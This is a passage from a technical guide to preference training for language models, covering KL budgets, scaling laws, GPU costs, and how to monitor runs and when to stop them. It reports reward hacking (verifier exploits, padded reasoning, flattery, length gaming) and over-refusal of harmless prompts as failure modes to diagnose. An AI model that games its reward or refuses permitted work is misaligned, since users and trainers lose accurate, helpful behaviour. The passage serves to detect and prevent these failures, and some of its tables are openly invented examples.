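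Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls, but they don't determine the exact curve, and the two formulas can put the peak at different KL divergences.

Most of this evidence comes from one summarisation task and one older model family, although Rafailov and colleagues saw the same trend with Gemma 2 2B on HH-RLHF. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that draws on both studies, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

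### How much a nat allows

Best-of-N has a known KL divergence, so no one needs to estimate it from samples:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

To derive it, let $u$ be the fraction of the reference model's responses that score below a given response. Best-of-N multiplies that response's probability by $Nu^{N-1}$. For the winning response, $\log u$ averages $-1/N$, so the log-ratio averages $\log N + (N-1)(-1/N)$.

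| N | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 | 8,192 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

The formula assumes that no two responses tie. When the same response can appear more than once, the true divergence is lower. In the three-response example from the start, best-of-64 has a divergence of 2.8 nats instead of 3.2.

KL divergence also limits how common a rare behaviour can become. If the reference model does something in a fraction $q$ of its responses, a policy that always does it has a divergence of at least $-\log q$. A budget of 5 nats is enough for a policy to always do something that the reference model does once in 148 responses, and 10 nats is enough for something it does once in 22,000.

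Suppose annotators have compared 10,000 pairs, or 20,000 responses. With a KL budget above about 10 nats, the policy can adopt a habit so rare that it probably appeared in none of those responses, so annotators would have had no chance to judge it. This suggests the budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

### How the budget grows with data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias made this idea precise in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they show that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

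$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

When $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, the KL budget is the bottleneck and more labels don't help. Raising $K$ beyond $\log M$ only adds risk, because the labels are then the bottleneck.

In this model, each possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A response suits a prompt with probability $p$, which represents how well labels carry over from one prompt to another. The starting policy is independent of the rewards. The trained policy can depend on the comparisons in any way, so the upper limit applies to every reward model and training algorithm.

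The KL budget limits how much the mean reward can rise. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the chosen response's reward under the starting policy. A standard inequality shows that moving $K$ nats away can raise the mean reward by at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

**The data limit the gain.** A set of $M$ comparisons includes at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. The policy therefore can't do better than choosing the best of the $2pM$ labelled candidates. The expected maximum of that many normal variables is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the mean.

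A policy can nearly achieve the upper limit on gain. The proof ranks about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses completely by comparing every pair, which uses all $M$ comparisons. For each prompt, the policy draws about $e^K$ of the suitable responses at random and picks the highest-ranked, which keeps it within the budget of $K$ nats. Because the proof ranks only $\sqrt{2M}$ responses instead of $2M$, the guaranteed gain can fall short of the upper limit by a factor of about $\sqrt 2$. With noisy labels, the policy ranks responses by how often they win, and the errors average out as $M$ grows.

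Aouad and colleagues then tested how gold reward grows with data, using Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold reward model. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and paired them into up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained Qwen3 reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then recorded the highest gold reward each one produced on 128 new prompts, using either best-of-N or reweighted samples.

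The table shows how much of the variation in peak gold reward ($R^2$) each formula explains for reweighted samples:

| Reward model | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The 1.7B model with exact labels reached 0.989 for √log M. Results for best-of-N were nearly identical.

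These fits leave little doubt that gains grow very slowly with data, but they are weaker evidence for the square root in √log M. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the exact ones, log M fitted about as well. At 0.6B, the tests couldn't separate the two formulas even with exact labels. The choice of formula matters in practice because going from 30,000 to 300,000 pairs raises √log M by 11% but log M by 22%.

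### Why log M is not a setting to copy

There are several reasons not to set the KL budget to the natural logarithm of the number of preference pairs, although it would be convenient. For 30,000 pairs, this would give a budget of 10.3 nats.

The theory doesn't determine the KL budget $K$, because Aouad and colleagues' rule is that $K$ should grow like $\log(pM)$, and nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. For 30,000 pairs, the budget is 10.3 nats if $p$ is 1 but 3.4 nats if $p$ is 0.001. At the lower value, ten times more data would add about 30% to the gain instead of 11%.

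The experiment also couldn't test log M as a budget for most of its datasets, because log M is more than 9 nats above about 8,000 pairs. Best-of-8,192 reaches only 8.0 nats, and reweighting 8,192 samples can't exceed 9.0. The results suggest that the peak reward grows, but they don't show that the peak comes at log M.

The experiment also used 300 pairs for every prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. A team with 20,000 pairs on 20,000 prompts has far more variety at the same $M$. Each reward model trained for a single pass, with 600 comparisons per update, so the one with the least data received just one update. Some of the measured benefit of more data may have come from longer training.

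Aouad and colleagues trained no policy and used no human labels. Their idealised optimisers use all their KL divergence to increase reward, whereas Gao and colleagues found that much of PPO's divergence comes from other changes. A real run might peak at a KL well above log M for that reason, or below it because human labels have systematic biases that more data won't remove.

The law is still useful for planning. Under its idealised form, doubling the dataset from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs raises the achievable gain by about 3% and justifies only 0.7 nats of extra KL budget, so a team that doubles its data shouldn't double its budget.

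### Why many runs drop the penalty

Lambert's *Lecture 10* says the KL penalty is disappearing from training with verifiable rewards. The team behind the open model GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

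The main reason, as with Olmo 3, is that answer-checking programs stay accurate as the policy drifts. Agents that make many tool calls also tend to fail because of the mismatch between sampling and training described earlier, and a penalty measured from the SFT checkpoint does little to prevent this. Removing the reference model saves memory too.

The argument about accuracy doesn't apply to a learned reward model. In his book chapter *Regularization*, Lambert still describes a KL penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF in 2026. For example, *PAIR* (2026) trained agents using GRPO with a learned reward computed from a model's internal activations, and kept a light KL penalty of β = 0.01. Its learning rate was only 3 × 10⁻⁷ because the reward saturated within 100 steps at rates of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and above.

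Drift from the starting model causes problems even with verifiable rewards. Lambert cites experiments in which KL divergence from the starting model explained 96% of the variation in how much a model forgot earlier tasks. Checkers can also have exploitable errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change, so exploits stay rare only if they are rare in the reference model and the divergence is small. A divergence of one nat is enough to raise an exploit from 0.1% of responses to about 22%.

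A team can drop the KL penalty and still keep a KL budget. Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs still had a best checkpoint, and a team can find such a checkpoint by measuring KL divergence and stopping in time. The penalty is mainly a safeguard against overshooting the budget between measurements.

### Finding the budget for a 7B model

1. **Choose an independent judge.** Set aside 1,000 prompts that appear in neither the preference data nor the policy's training prompts. The judge should come from a different model family than the reward model and should not have trained on the same labels. If it shares the reward model's errors, its curve will keep rising after the real one has turned. Check it against the human labels from the pilot first.

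2. **Trace the curve.** For reinforcement learning, train once with a weak penalty and save a checkpoint every 25 steps. Without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so equally spaced checkpoints are also about equally spaced in $d$. Then run a stronger β and see whether its checkpoints fall on the same curve. For DPO, train at three or more values of β and save at least four checkpoints per epoch.

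3. **Judge every checkpoint against the SFT checkpoint.** Measure the KL divergence of each one as described in the previous section, and have the judge compare responses in both orders. Six checkpoints with 1,000 comparisons each cost about $36 at the AI-judge prices assumed earlier. These results are invented:

| KL (nats) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the SFT checkpoint | 58% | 63% | 66% | 64% | 63% | 58% |

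4. **Fit the curve instead of picking the highest point.** Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the top three or four checkpoints are hard to tell apart. Subtract 50% from each win rate and fit both of Gao and colleagues' formulas by least squares. Here the reinforcement learning formula puts the peak at 9.4 nats and the best-of-N formula puts it at 12.3. If the budget is important, repeat the run with another seed. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), reward-model scores didn't rise steadily with KL divergence across a sweep of the KL coefficient, which suggests considerable noise between training runs.

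5. **Stop before the peak.** About two-thirds of the lower estimate is a reasonable rule of thumb, which gives a budget of 6 nats here. At that point the two fitted curves are at 98% and 91% of their maximum. Have people compare the checkpoint nearest the budget with the one nearest the peak. At $5 per judgement, 300 comparisons cost $1,500 and will reveal a large difference, though not a small one.

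6. **Turn the budget into a setting.** If rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the exact solution at a given β has a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$, a budget of 6 nats corresponds to β = 0.29, and β = 0.05 corresponds to 200 nats. A few hundred steps at β = 0.05 may therefore end long before the penalty stops the drift. In that case, either raise β or keep the low value and stop when the measured divergence reaches the budget.

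7. **Treat a missing peak as a finding.** If the win rate is still rising at the last checkpoint, extend the run before setting a budget, and look at the responses in case the judge is rewarding the same flaw as the reward model. If the win rate falls from the first checkpoint onwards, no budget will help, and the reward model or the preference pairs need work.

8. **Repeat when the inputs change.** New preference data, a retrained reward model, different prompts or much longer responses can all move the peak. A short run with four checkpoints around the old budget is usually enough to show whether it still holds.

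## Compute: memory, GPU-hours and where to spend them

Finding good settings and a KL budget takes many training runs, so a team needs to know how much memory and how many GPU-hours each run needs. Memory determines which runs fit on the available GPUs, and the number of operations determines how long those runs take.

### Memory by method

Full training with the Adam optimiser in mixed precision takes about 16 bytes per parameter. The 16-bit weight and its gradient take two bytes each, a 32-bit copy of the weight takes four, and Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square take four each. A 7B model therefore takes about 112 GB, more than the 80 GB on an H100 GPU. A frozen model needs only its 16-bit weights, which take 14 GB.

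| GB | Trained models | Frozen models | Total | Per GPU, split over 8 | Total with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model training | 112 | 0 | 112 | 14 | 15 |
| DPO | 112 | 14 | 126 | 16 | 15 |
| GRPO or RLOO, 7B reward model | 112 | 28 | 140 | 18 | 29 |
| PPO, 7B reward model and critic | 224 | 28 | 252 | 32 | 43 |

These totals leave out activations and generation caches. The 56 GB that Lambert gives for PPO's four models covers only their 16-bit weights. The rest of the PPO total is gradients and optimiser states for the policy and the critic.

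**Sharding** gives each GPU a fraction of the weights, gradients and optimiser states. The GPUs exchange the pieces they need as they compute, which slows training somewhat. A DPO run just fits on two 80 GB GPUs, using 63 GB on each, and eight GPUs leave plenty of room for long responses.

**Precomputed reference probabilities** let DPO train without the frozen reference model in memory. The code runs every pair through the reference model once and stores two log-probabilities per pair, which take up 1.6 MB for 200,000 pairs. Later runs on the same pairs can reuse them if the chat template and truncation stay the same. Reinforcement learning can't precompute them because it generates new responses for each batch. But the code needs the reference and reward models only once per batch, so it can keep both in CPU memory while the policy updates.

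**LoRA** needs gradients and optimiser states only for the two thin matrices it adds beside each large one. At rank 16, the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Adapters on every linear layer of a 7B model have about 40 million weights in total and take up 0.6 GB with their optimiser states. The reference model needs no extra memory, because it is the same model with the adapters switched off.

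Another option is to store the optimiser's averages less precisely. Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B with an 8-bit version of Adam, which cuts memory from 16 bytes per parameter to about 10 if the 32-bit copy of the weights is kept. Dropping that copy is risky at the learning rates used for preference training. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at 1 × 10⁻⁶ a weight of 0.02 changes by 0.005%. The common 16-bit format, bfloat16, can only represent changes of about 0.4% or more, so rounding would erase most updates.

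Activations take little memory if the code uses gradient checkpointing, which stores one vector per layer for each token and recomputes the rest. With 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, two 1,000-token responses need 0.5 GB. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the scores for every vocabulary entry take 0.8 GB for the same 2,000 tokens, and Lambert's sample code creates a second copy when it takes logarithms.

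Generating text requires caching the keys and values of earlier tokens, which can take 0.5 MB per token in a model of this shape. A hundred responses of 1,000 tokens would then fill 52 GB. Models that share keys and values among attention heads need a quarter of that or less.

### GPU-hours for DPO and reward models

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes four. DPO therefore needs six for the policy and two for the reference model. With 200,000 pairs and two responses of 1,000 tokens each, prompt included, the total is

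$$200{,}000 \times 2 \times 1{,}000 \times 7\times10^9 \times 8 \approx 2.2\times10^{19}.$$

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit precision. At 40% of that rate, the run takes about 16 hours on one GPU. Ettinger and colleagues reached about 43% when pretraining Olmo 3 7B, processing 7,700 tokens per second per GPU, so 40% is possible with well-optimised code.

Preference training is usually less efficient. Dutulescu and colleagues needed about 40 GPU-hours for 209,000 pairs, although they limited each pair's text to 2,048 tokens. They don't break this time down, but ordinary inefficiencies could explain it. Gradient checkpointing adds another forward pass, which raises the estimate from 16 to about 20 hours. Padding in 30% of each batch's positions would raise it to 29 hours, and utilisation of 29% instead of 40% would raise it to 40.

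The 8B runs by Mahadik and colleagues, described in the section on DPO, took 3.2 GPU-hours per 10,000 pairs on UltraFeedback and 4.1 on Olmo 3's pairs, compared with 1.9 for Dutulescu and colleagues. The operation count predicts only 0.8. Tripling the count gives a reasonable estimate for planning, which a measurement can replace after the first 50 updates.

Reward-model training has no reference model, so it takes six operations instead of eight. One epoch on 20,000 pairs of the same length works out to 1.2 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. *A Long Way to Go* reports 2 GPU-hours per 10,000 examples, which would be 4 GPU-hours here, again about three times the calculated figure.

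The operation count is better at predicting the relative GPU time of two methods. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) used LoRA to train models to find matching and conflicting statements in two texts. Three epochs on one H100 took 11.0 hours for SFT and 32.6 for DPO, a ratio of 3.0. LoRA skips the gradients of the frozen weights, so with checkpointing SFT takes six operations per token and DPO takes eight on each of two responses. The predicted ratio is therefore 16/6, or about 2.7.

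### GPU-hours for an online run

The first RLOO or GRPO run suggested earlier has 200 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, for a total of 204,800 responses. At 500 tokens per response, the policy generates 102 million tokens.

Generation uses little of a GPU's arithmetic capacity because the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory to add one token to each response in progress. Ettinger and colleagues measured 2,949 tokens per second on a node with eight A100 GPUs. At that rate, generation used 43% of the node's memory bandwidth but only 1% of its arithmetic capacity. If the 7B policy generates at this rate, the run needs 9.6 hours on the node, or 77 GPU-hours.

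The remaining work takes 12 operations per parameter per token. The update takes six, and the reference model, the reward model and the policy's own log-probabilities take two each. With 1,000 tokens per sequence, including the prompt, this work takes 12 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or about 36 with the planning factor of three. PPO adds eight operations per parameter per token for the critic.

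| Run with a 7B model | Operation count at 40% utilisation | Generation | Plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 20,000 pairs, one epoch | 1.2 hours | – | 4 GPU-hours |
| DPO, 20,000 pairs | 1.6 hours | – | 4–8 GPU-hours |
| RLOO or GRPO, 200 steps | 12 hours | 77 hours | 113 GPU-hours |
| PPO, 200 steps | 20 hours | 77 hours | 137 GPU-hours |

The generation estimate may be too high for chat. The benchmark allowed outputs of up to 32,000 tokens and generated only 128 responses at a time. Shorter responses need less cache, so a GPU can process more of them each time it reads the weights. The H100 is also faster than the A100.

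Hossain and Karmaker's GRPO runs provide a rough check on the estimate above of 0.55 GPU-hours per thousand responses. Their runs averaged 80 hours on two to four H100s, or 160 to 320 GPU-hours, for about 406,000 responses of up to 3,000 tokens. That is 0.4 to 0.8 GPU-hours per thousand responses.

### What asynchronous sampling saves

Asynchronous sampling runs generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs. This halves the time per step if the two take equally long, and saves less if they don't. In one of Olmo 3's main reinforcement learning runs, each step took 1,000 seconds to generate responses and 125 to train on them. Running them one after the other would have taken 1,125 seconds, so overlapping them saved only 11%.

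Generating faster helped far more. Ettinger and colleagues added three improvements to their older code in turn:

| Code | Tokens per second | Speed-up from this change |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 version | 881 | – |
| With continuous batching | 975 | 1.1× |
| With better threading | 1,358 | 1.4× |
| With in-flight updates | 2,949 | 2.2× |

Continuous batching starts a new response as soon as another ends, instead of waiting for the longest one in the batch to finish. Olmo 3's responses averaged 14,628 tokens with a limit of 32,000, so waiting could have wasted up to 54% of the generation capacity. With a 500-token average and a 2,000-token limit, the waste could reach 75%, so short chat responses need continuous batching too.

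With in-flight updates, the generating GPUs can load new weights partway through a response, so more than one version of the policy may write it. Ettinger and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy, but their rewards came mostly from programs that check answers, so a team using a learned reward model should compare short runs with and without in-flight updates.

Together, the improvements cut one pass over the 7B reasoning model's prompts from 14 days on nine nodes to seven days on five. At eight GPUs per node, GPU-hours fell from about 24,200 to 6,700. The faster pass still used about 60 times as many GPU-hours as the 200-step chat run above, largely because the reasoning traces averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

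Even when generation and training overlap, the division of GPUs between them matters. The 7B reasoning run used seven nodes for generation and two for training, and the training nodes were still idle about 75% of the time. Generation therefore used roughly 14 times as much compute as training. A chat run needs a smaller ratio, which a team can find by timing ten steps and moving GPUs to whichever side is slower.

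### LoRA or full training?

LoRA saves a lot of memory but less computation. Updating the policy takes four operations per parameter per token instead of six, and generation takes about as much computation as before. LoRA therefore helps most when a team has a single GPU, and only a little when it already has a node of eight.

Whether LoRA lowers quality in preference training is less clear, and Li's check at 3B, described earlier, didn't settle it. Dutulescu and colleagues cite earlier evidence on PiSSA, a version of LoRA whose adapters start from the largest components of each weight matrix. Its training loss stayed close to that of full fine-tuning at ranks from 1 to 128. But similar training loss doesn't guarantee equally good responses, and Dutulescu and colleagues still trained the whole model for their own DPO runs.

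Small adapters probably have enough capacity for a small preference dataset. Each label records only which of two responses is better, so 20,000 labels contain at most 20,000 bits of information, while a rank-16 adapter has 40 million weights. Capacity may matter more if the responses come from a stronger model and contain knowledge that the policy lacks.

The learning rate can determine which training method looks best. Hossain and Karmaker used 2 × 10⁻⁴ for SFT but 5 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO and GRPO, all with rank 16. SFT gave the largest gains, raising Qwen3-8B by 15 to 28 points on their tasks. The lower learning rate for DPO and GRPO could partly explain this difference. SFT also had an advantage because every training example came with a correct answer to imitate.

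LoRA is a sensible choice for a first project on one GPU. A team that has enough compute for full training should run both methods on the same 5,000 pairs, trying at least three learning rates for each and extending the range for LoRA ten times higher. Using full training's learning rate for LoRA would probably make LoRA look worse than it is.

### Sweeps, failed runs and evaluation

The final run is often a small part of the total. Ettinger and colleagues describe how they spent their time on Olmo 3 32B, which took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. At their price of $2 per H100-hour, the total was $2.75 million. Post-training took about nine of those days:

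- **SFT** took two days. Four runs at different learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, used 36,864 GPU-hours, or about $74,000. Evaluation, merging and checking checkpoints took another 12 hours.
- **DPO** needed about 18 hours for a full sweep of learning rates, with 64 GPUs per run. Cluster failures stretched this over several days.
- **Reinforcement learning** took about five days, at least one of which the team lost to instability.

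These figures exclude most of the research, because the team developed the recipe on models of 7B or smaller. Even at that scale, reinforcement learning took too much compute to test every choice. The team tried individual datasets for 500 to 1,000 steps, tested changes to the algorithm on mathematics alone and ran the full mixture only periodically. A 7B project can save compute in the same way by testing code on a 1B model and data in short runs. It should still tune learning rates and β on the 7B model.

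A sweep can easily use more compute than a new method. Dutulescu and colleagues tried seven values of β. At 40 GPU-hours per run, training standard DPO at all seven takes 280 GPU-hours, more than four times as many as computing their token weights.

Evaluation can take as many GPU-hours as training. Hossain and Karmaker needed 6 to 12 hours on one H100 to generate a model's answers for each of their four tasks, about as long as SFT on one task. For Olmo 3's base models, Ettinger and colleagues chose the number of samples so that each task would take less than 30 minutes on one H100 with a 7B model. Within that limit, ten benchmarks take less than 5 GPU-hours per checkpoint. It also makes sense to run two or three benchmarks on every checkpoint and the full set only on promising checkpoints.

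### Where the next $200 should go

Suppose a team has 20,000 pairs, a 7B reward model and a working training pipeline. At $2 per GPU-hour and the AI-judge prices assumed earlier, several improvements cost about the same:

| Improvement | Extra cost | Evidence of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Eight more DPO settings, with evaluation | $230 | Best and worst settings differed by more than DPO's whole gain at 4B |
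| 20,000 more AI-labelled pairs | $160 | About 3% more achievable gain under the idealised data law |
| A 70B reward model instead of 7B | $170 | PPO's average rose from 64.9 to 65.8 in the 2024 comparison on Llama 3 8B |
| 16 responses per prompt instead of 8 | $230 | About half the gradient variance |

The studies behind this table measured different things, so the ranking is partly judgement. Tuning should come first if the team has tried only one or two settings. A bad learning rate can cancel the gains from everything else, and a grid of nine settings will usually reveal it. Once results from neighbouring settings differ no more than results from repeated runs with different seeds, more tuning mostly selects lucky runs.

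Training on half of the pairs, as suggested earlier, shows whether more are worth buying. The $160 in the table covers only AI labels. Human labels for the next 20,000 pairs would cost $100,000, at $5 per judgement. Human labels make sense where AI judges disagree with the model's intended users.

A larger reward model takes little compute, but the obstacle is memory. Training a 70B model on 20,000 pairs and using it to score one online run costs $170 in total. The training needs about 1,120 GB of memory before activations, or 14 GPUs with 80 GB each. Using a public reward model of that size avoids the training, but its weights still need two GPUs.

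Extra samples per prompt are usually the weakest purchase beyond eight. With $P$ prompts per batch and $K$ responses to each, the sampling variance of RLOO's gradient falls roughly as

$$\frac{1}{P(K-1)}.$$

Doubling $K$ from 2 to 4 divides the variance by 3, but doubling it from 8 to 16 divides the variance by only 2.1. Doubling the number of prompts uses the same compute and divides the variance by 2. It also reduces the variation between batches caused by their different prompts, so at $K = 8$ adding prompts is the better choice.

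None of this applies if the reward model has failed its tests, because fixing its data then comes first.

### Two complete budgets

The small project trains with DPO on 20,000 AI-labelled pairs. It tries nine settings and repeats the best two with another seed. People judge each of 500 pilot pairs three times and make 300 comparisons at the end.

In the larger project, the team has 100,000 AI-labelled pairs and buys one human judgement on each of another 10,000. It runs nine DPO settings to 30% of training and completes the best three. It then trains a reward model on all 110,000 pairs for two epochs at each of three learning rates. Next, it does six RLOO runs of 200 steps each, using two seeds for each of three values of β, and evaluates six checkpoints from every run. People judge the same pilot and make three rounds of 300 comparisons.

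Both budgets are based on 500-token responses and include 5 GPU-hours of benchmarks and 1,000 AI-judged comparisons per checkpoint. DPO takes 3.2 GPU-hours per 10,000 pairs. The 30% reserve for crashes and bugs seems prudent, given that the Olmo 3 team lost about a fifth of its reinforcement learning time.

| | Small project | Larger project |
|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled pairs | 20,000 | 100,000 |
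| Human-labelled pairs, including the pilot | 500 | 10,500 |
| Generating responses for the pairs | 15 GPU-hours | 83 GPU-hours |
| DPO runs | 70 GPU-hours | 152 GPU-hours |
| Reward model training and tests | – | 139 GPU-hours |
| RLOO runs | – | 678 GPU-hours |
| Benchmarks | 55 GPU-hours | 240 GPU-hours |
| Reserve | 42 GPU-hours | 388 GPU-hours |
| **Total GPU time** | **182 GPU-hours** | **1,680 GPU-hours** |
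| GPU cost at $2 per hour | $360 | $3,360 |
| AI judge | $190 | $890 |
| Human judgements | $9,000 | $62,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$9,550** | **$66,250** |

The runs that produce the final model use about 6 of the small project's 182 GPU-hours and 190 of the larger project's 1,680. In both projects, human judgements make up more than 90% of the cost. A team that needs to save money should reconsider how many labels it buys before it cuts the sweep or the benchmarks. In the small project, team members could judge the pilot themselves, which would reduce the total to about $2,000 plus their time.

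The $2 price comes from Ettinger and colleagues' 2025 report, and rental prices change. At $4 per hour, the small project would cost $360 more and the larger one $3,360 more. These figures exclude salaries and idle GPU time between runs. Renting an eight-GPU node for a month costs about $11,500 at $2 per GPU-hour, but the larger project keeps it busy for only nine days.

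## Monitoring a run and deciding when to stop

The training code records some measurements at every step with almost no overhead. Judged comparisons take longer, so a team makes them only on saved checkpoints, which are every 25 steps in the first run suggested earlier.

### What to log

The limits in the last column are rules of thumb for chat training at 7B.

| Measure | Usual course in a healthy run | Look closer when |
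|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, before the KL penalty | Rises quickly, then more slowly | It stays flat for 50 steps or leaps |
| KL from the SFT checkpoint, per response | Starts at zero and climbs smoothly | It doubles within a few steps |
| Mean response length | Stays within about 20% of the start | It keeps rising along with the reward |
| Share of responses cut off | Below 3% | It passes 5% |
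| Entropy per token | Falls slowly | It keeps falling while the reward is flat |
| Reward spread within a prompt | Shrinks slowly | It halves |
| PPO: critic loss | Falls, then levels off | It spikes or becomes undefined |
| DPO: chosen and rejected log-ratios | The gap widens, with the chosen one near zero | Both fall steeply |

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. RLinf's *Training Metrics* also recommends tracking the critic's explained variance, which is 1 when its predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than a constant.

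According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* manual page, the widely used TRL library logs KL only if β is above zero, and the default is zero. A run without a KL penalty therefore has no KL curve unless the team measures checkpoints separately. TRL's logged reward spread can mislead because it covers the whole batch, including differences between prompts. For example, if the batch standard deviation starts at 1.0 and the spread within prompts falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the policy has lost most of its training signal, but the logged value only falls to 0.96. TRL also counts prompts with zero spread, but that count misses the drop because learned reward models almost never give tied scores. The team has to add its own log of the average spread within prompts.

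TRL sums the entropy it calculates from sampled PPO responses over tokens, so the curve can rise as responses get longer even while the policy becomes less varied. For example, a 500-token response at 0.60 nats per token gives 300 nats, while a 700-token response at 0.45 gives 315. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* describes a second entropy value, computed from the full next-token distribution, which avoids this problem. For DPO, TRL multiplies the log-ratios by β, so a chosen "reward" of −0.5 at β = 0.1 means that the log-probability of the chosen responses is on average 5 nats lower than under the reference model.

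Someone should also read 20 responses from every checkpoint, 10 chosen at random and the 10 with the highest scores. Lambert's RLHF Book lists hedging, excessive apology, repeated text, sudden changes of language and stock phrases such as "Certainly!" among the signs of overoptimisation.

### When to stop

These invented results come from an RLOO run with a KL budget of 8 nats:

| Step | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
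|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| KL (nats) | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Mean length (tokens) | 420 | 430 | 450 | 560 | 710 |
| Cut off | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Entropy per token | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Win rate against SFT | – | 57% | 62% | 63% | 58% |

Between steps 100 and 150, the reward rises by 0.3 and responses grow by 24%, but the win rate gains only one point, well within the measurement error. The checkpoint from step 100 is the better choice because it does about as well at less than half the KL divergence. Hugging Face advises checking that the reward after the KL penalty keeps going up. This is a good test for bugs, but this run would probably pass it all the way to the end, so it wouldn't help in deciding when to stop.

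It helps to write the stopping rule before the run starts. A reasonable one is to stop when the KL divergence reaches the budget, or when two checkpoints in a row fail to beat the best earlier win rate by two points. The run should end at once if the loss is undefined or more than 10% of responses are cut off.

A team can't copy the stopping step from an earlier run. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems under 33 recipes. The step at which reward hacking began depended on the recipe, the starting model's tendency to hack, and chance. Sampling more responses per prompt made hacking start sooner, and ordering prompts from easy to hard made it worse. These timings come from coding tasks, so they don't apply to chat.

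Some evidence suggests that stopping a run in response to warnings works. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a Llama 2 7B run that stopped when a detector signalled reward hacking beat a run with a KL penalty. However, GPT-4 both judged the responses and identified which ones were hacked, so the judgments and the hacking labels may share errors.

### Common failures and first remedies

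| Failure | Pattern | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers that are no better | Length and reward rise together, win rate at equal length is flat | Reward model credits length | Apply the length correction, then rebalance the pairs |
| Repeated phrases or formatting | Entropy falls, samples share openings or headings | Reward model credits a style or filler | Give filler no reward, add tied pairs that differ only in style |
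| Flattery | Training logs look normal, agreement with false opinions rises | Labels favour agreement | Add pairs whose chosen response corrects the user |
| Excessive refusal | Short answers score well, refusals of harmless prompts rise | Too many safety pairs reward refusing | Add harmless lookalike prompts with helpful chosen responses |
| Sudden KL jump | KL and probability ratios spike together | High learning rate, outdated samples or a bug | Go back one checkpoint, inspect the batch, halve the learning rate |
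| Collapse of variety | Entropy and spread within prompts fall, reward levels off | Low β or too many steps | Go back, raise β, lower the learning rate |
| Flat reward | No rise from the start | See below | Check KL first |

*Chart-RVR* (2025) trained models to reason about charts and rewarded longer reasoning. Some policies padded their reasoning with newlines or repetition, usually early in training, and the resulting collapse could be permanent. The fix was to give half the length reward at 100 tokens and the full reward only above a higher threshold, with no reward for more than five newlines in a row. The Beam run described earlier, which used a learned judge, also collapsed after an early peak.

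**Refusals** are mostly a data problem. In 2023, Llama 2's chat model became known for declining to explain how to kill a Linux process. Lambert attributes such behaviour to data guidelines and system prompts more than to RLHF, and recommends changing the training data. He adds that heavily post-trained models are harder to change, so a team should test its SFT checkpoint for over-refusal before blaming preference training.

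**KL jumps.** Lambert says a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. His example of a healthy curve is a 7B OLMo 2 run with β = 0, in which KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. A single odd token can also cause an apparent jump if the code logs k3, so it's worth recomputing KL with k1 before changing anything.

**Collapse of variety.** The objective itself causes some loss of variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that, with two possible responses, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer that response. If 60% of people prefer one of two synonyms and the reference model uses both equally often, the optimal policy uses the preferred synonym 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

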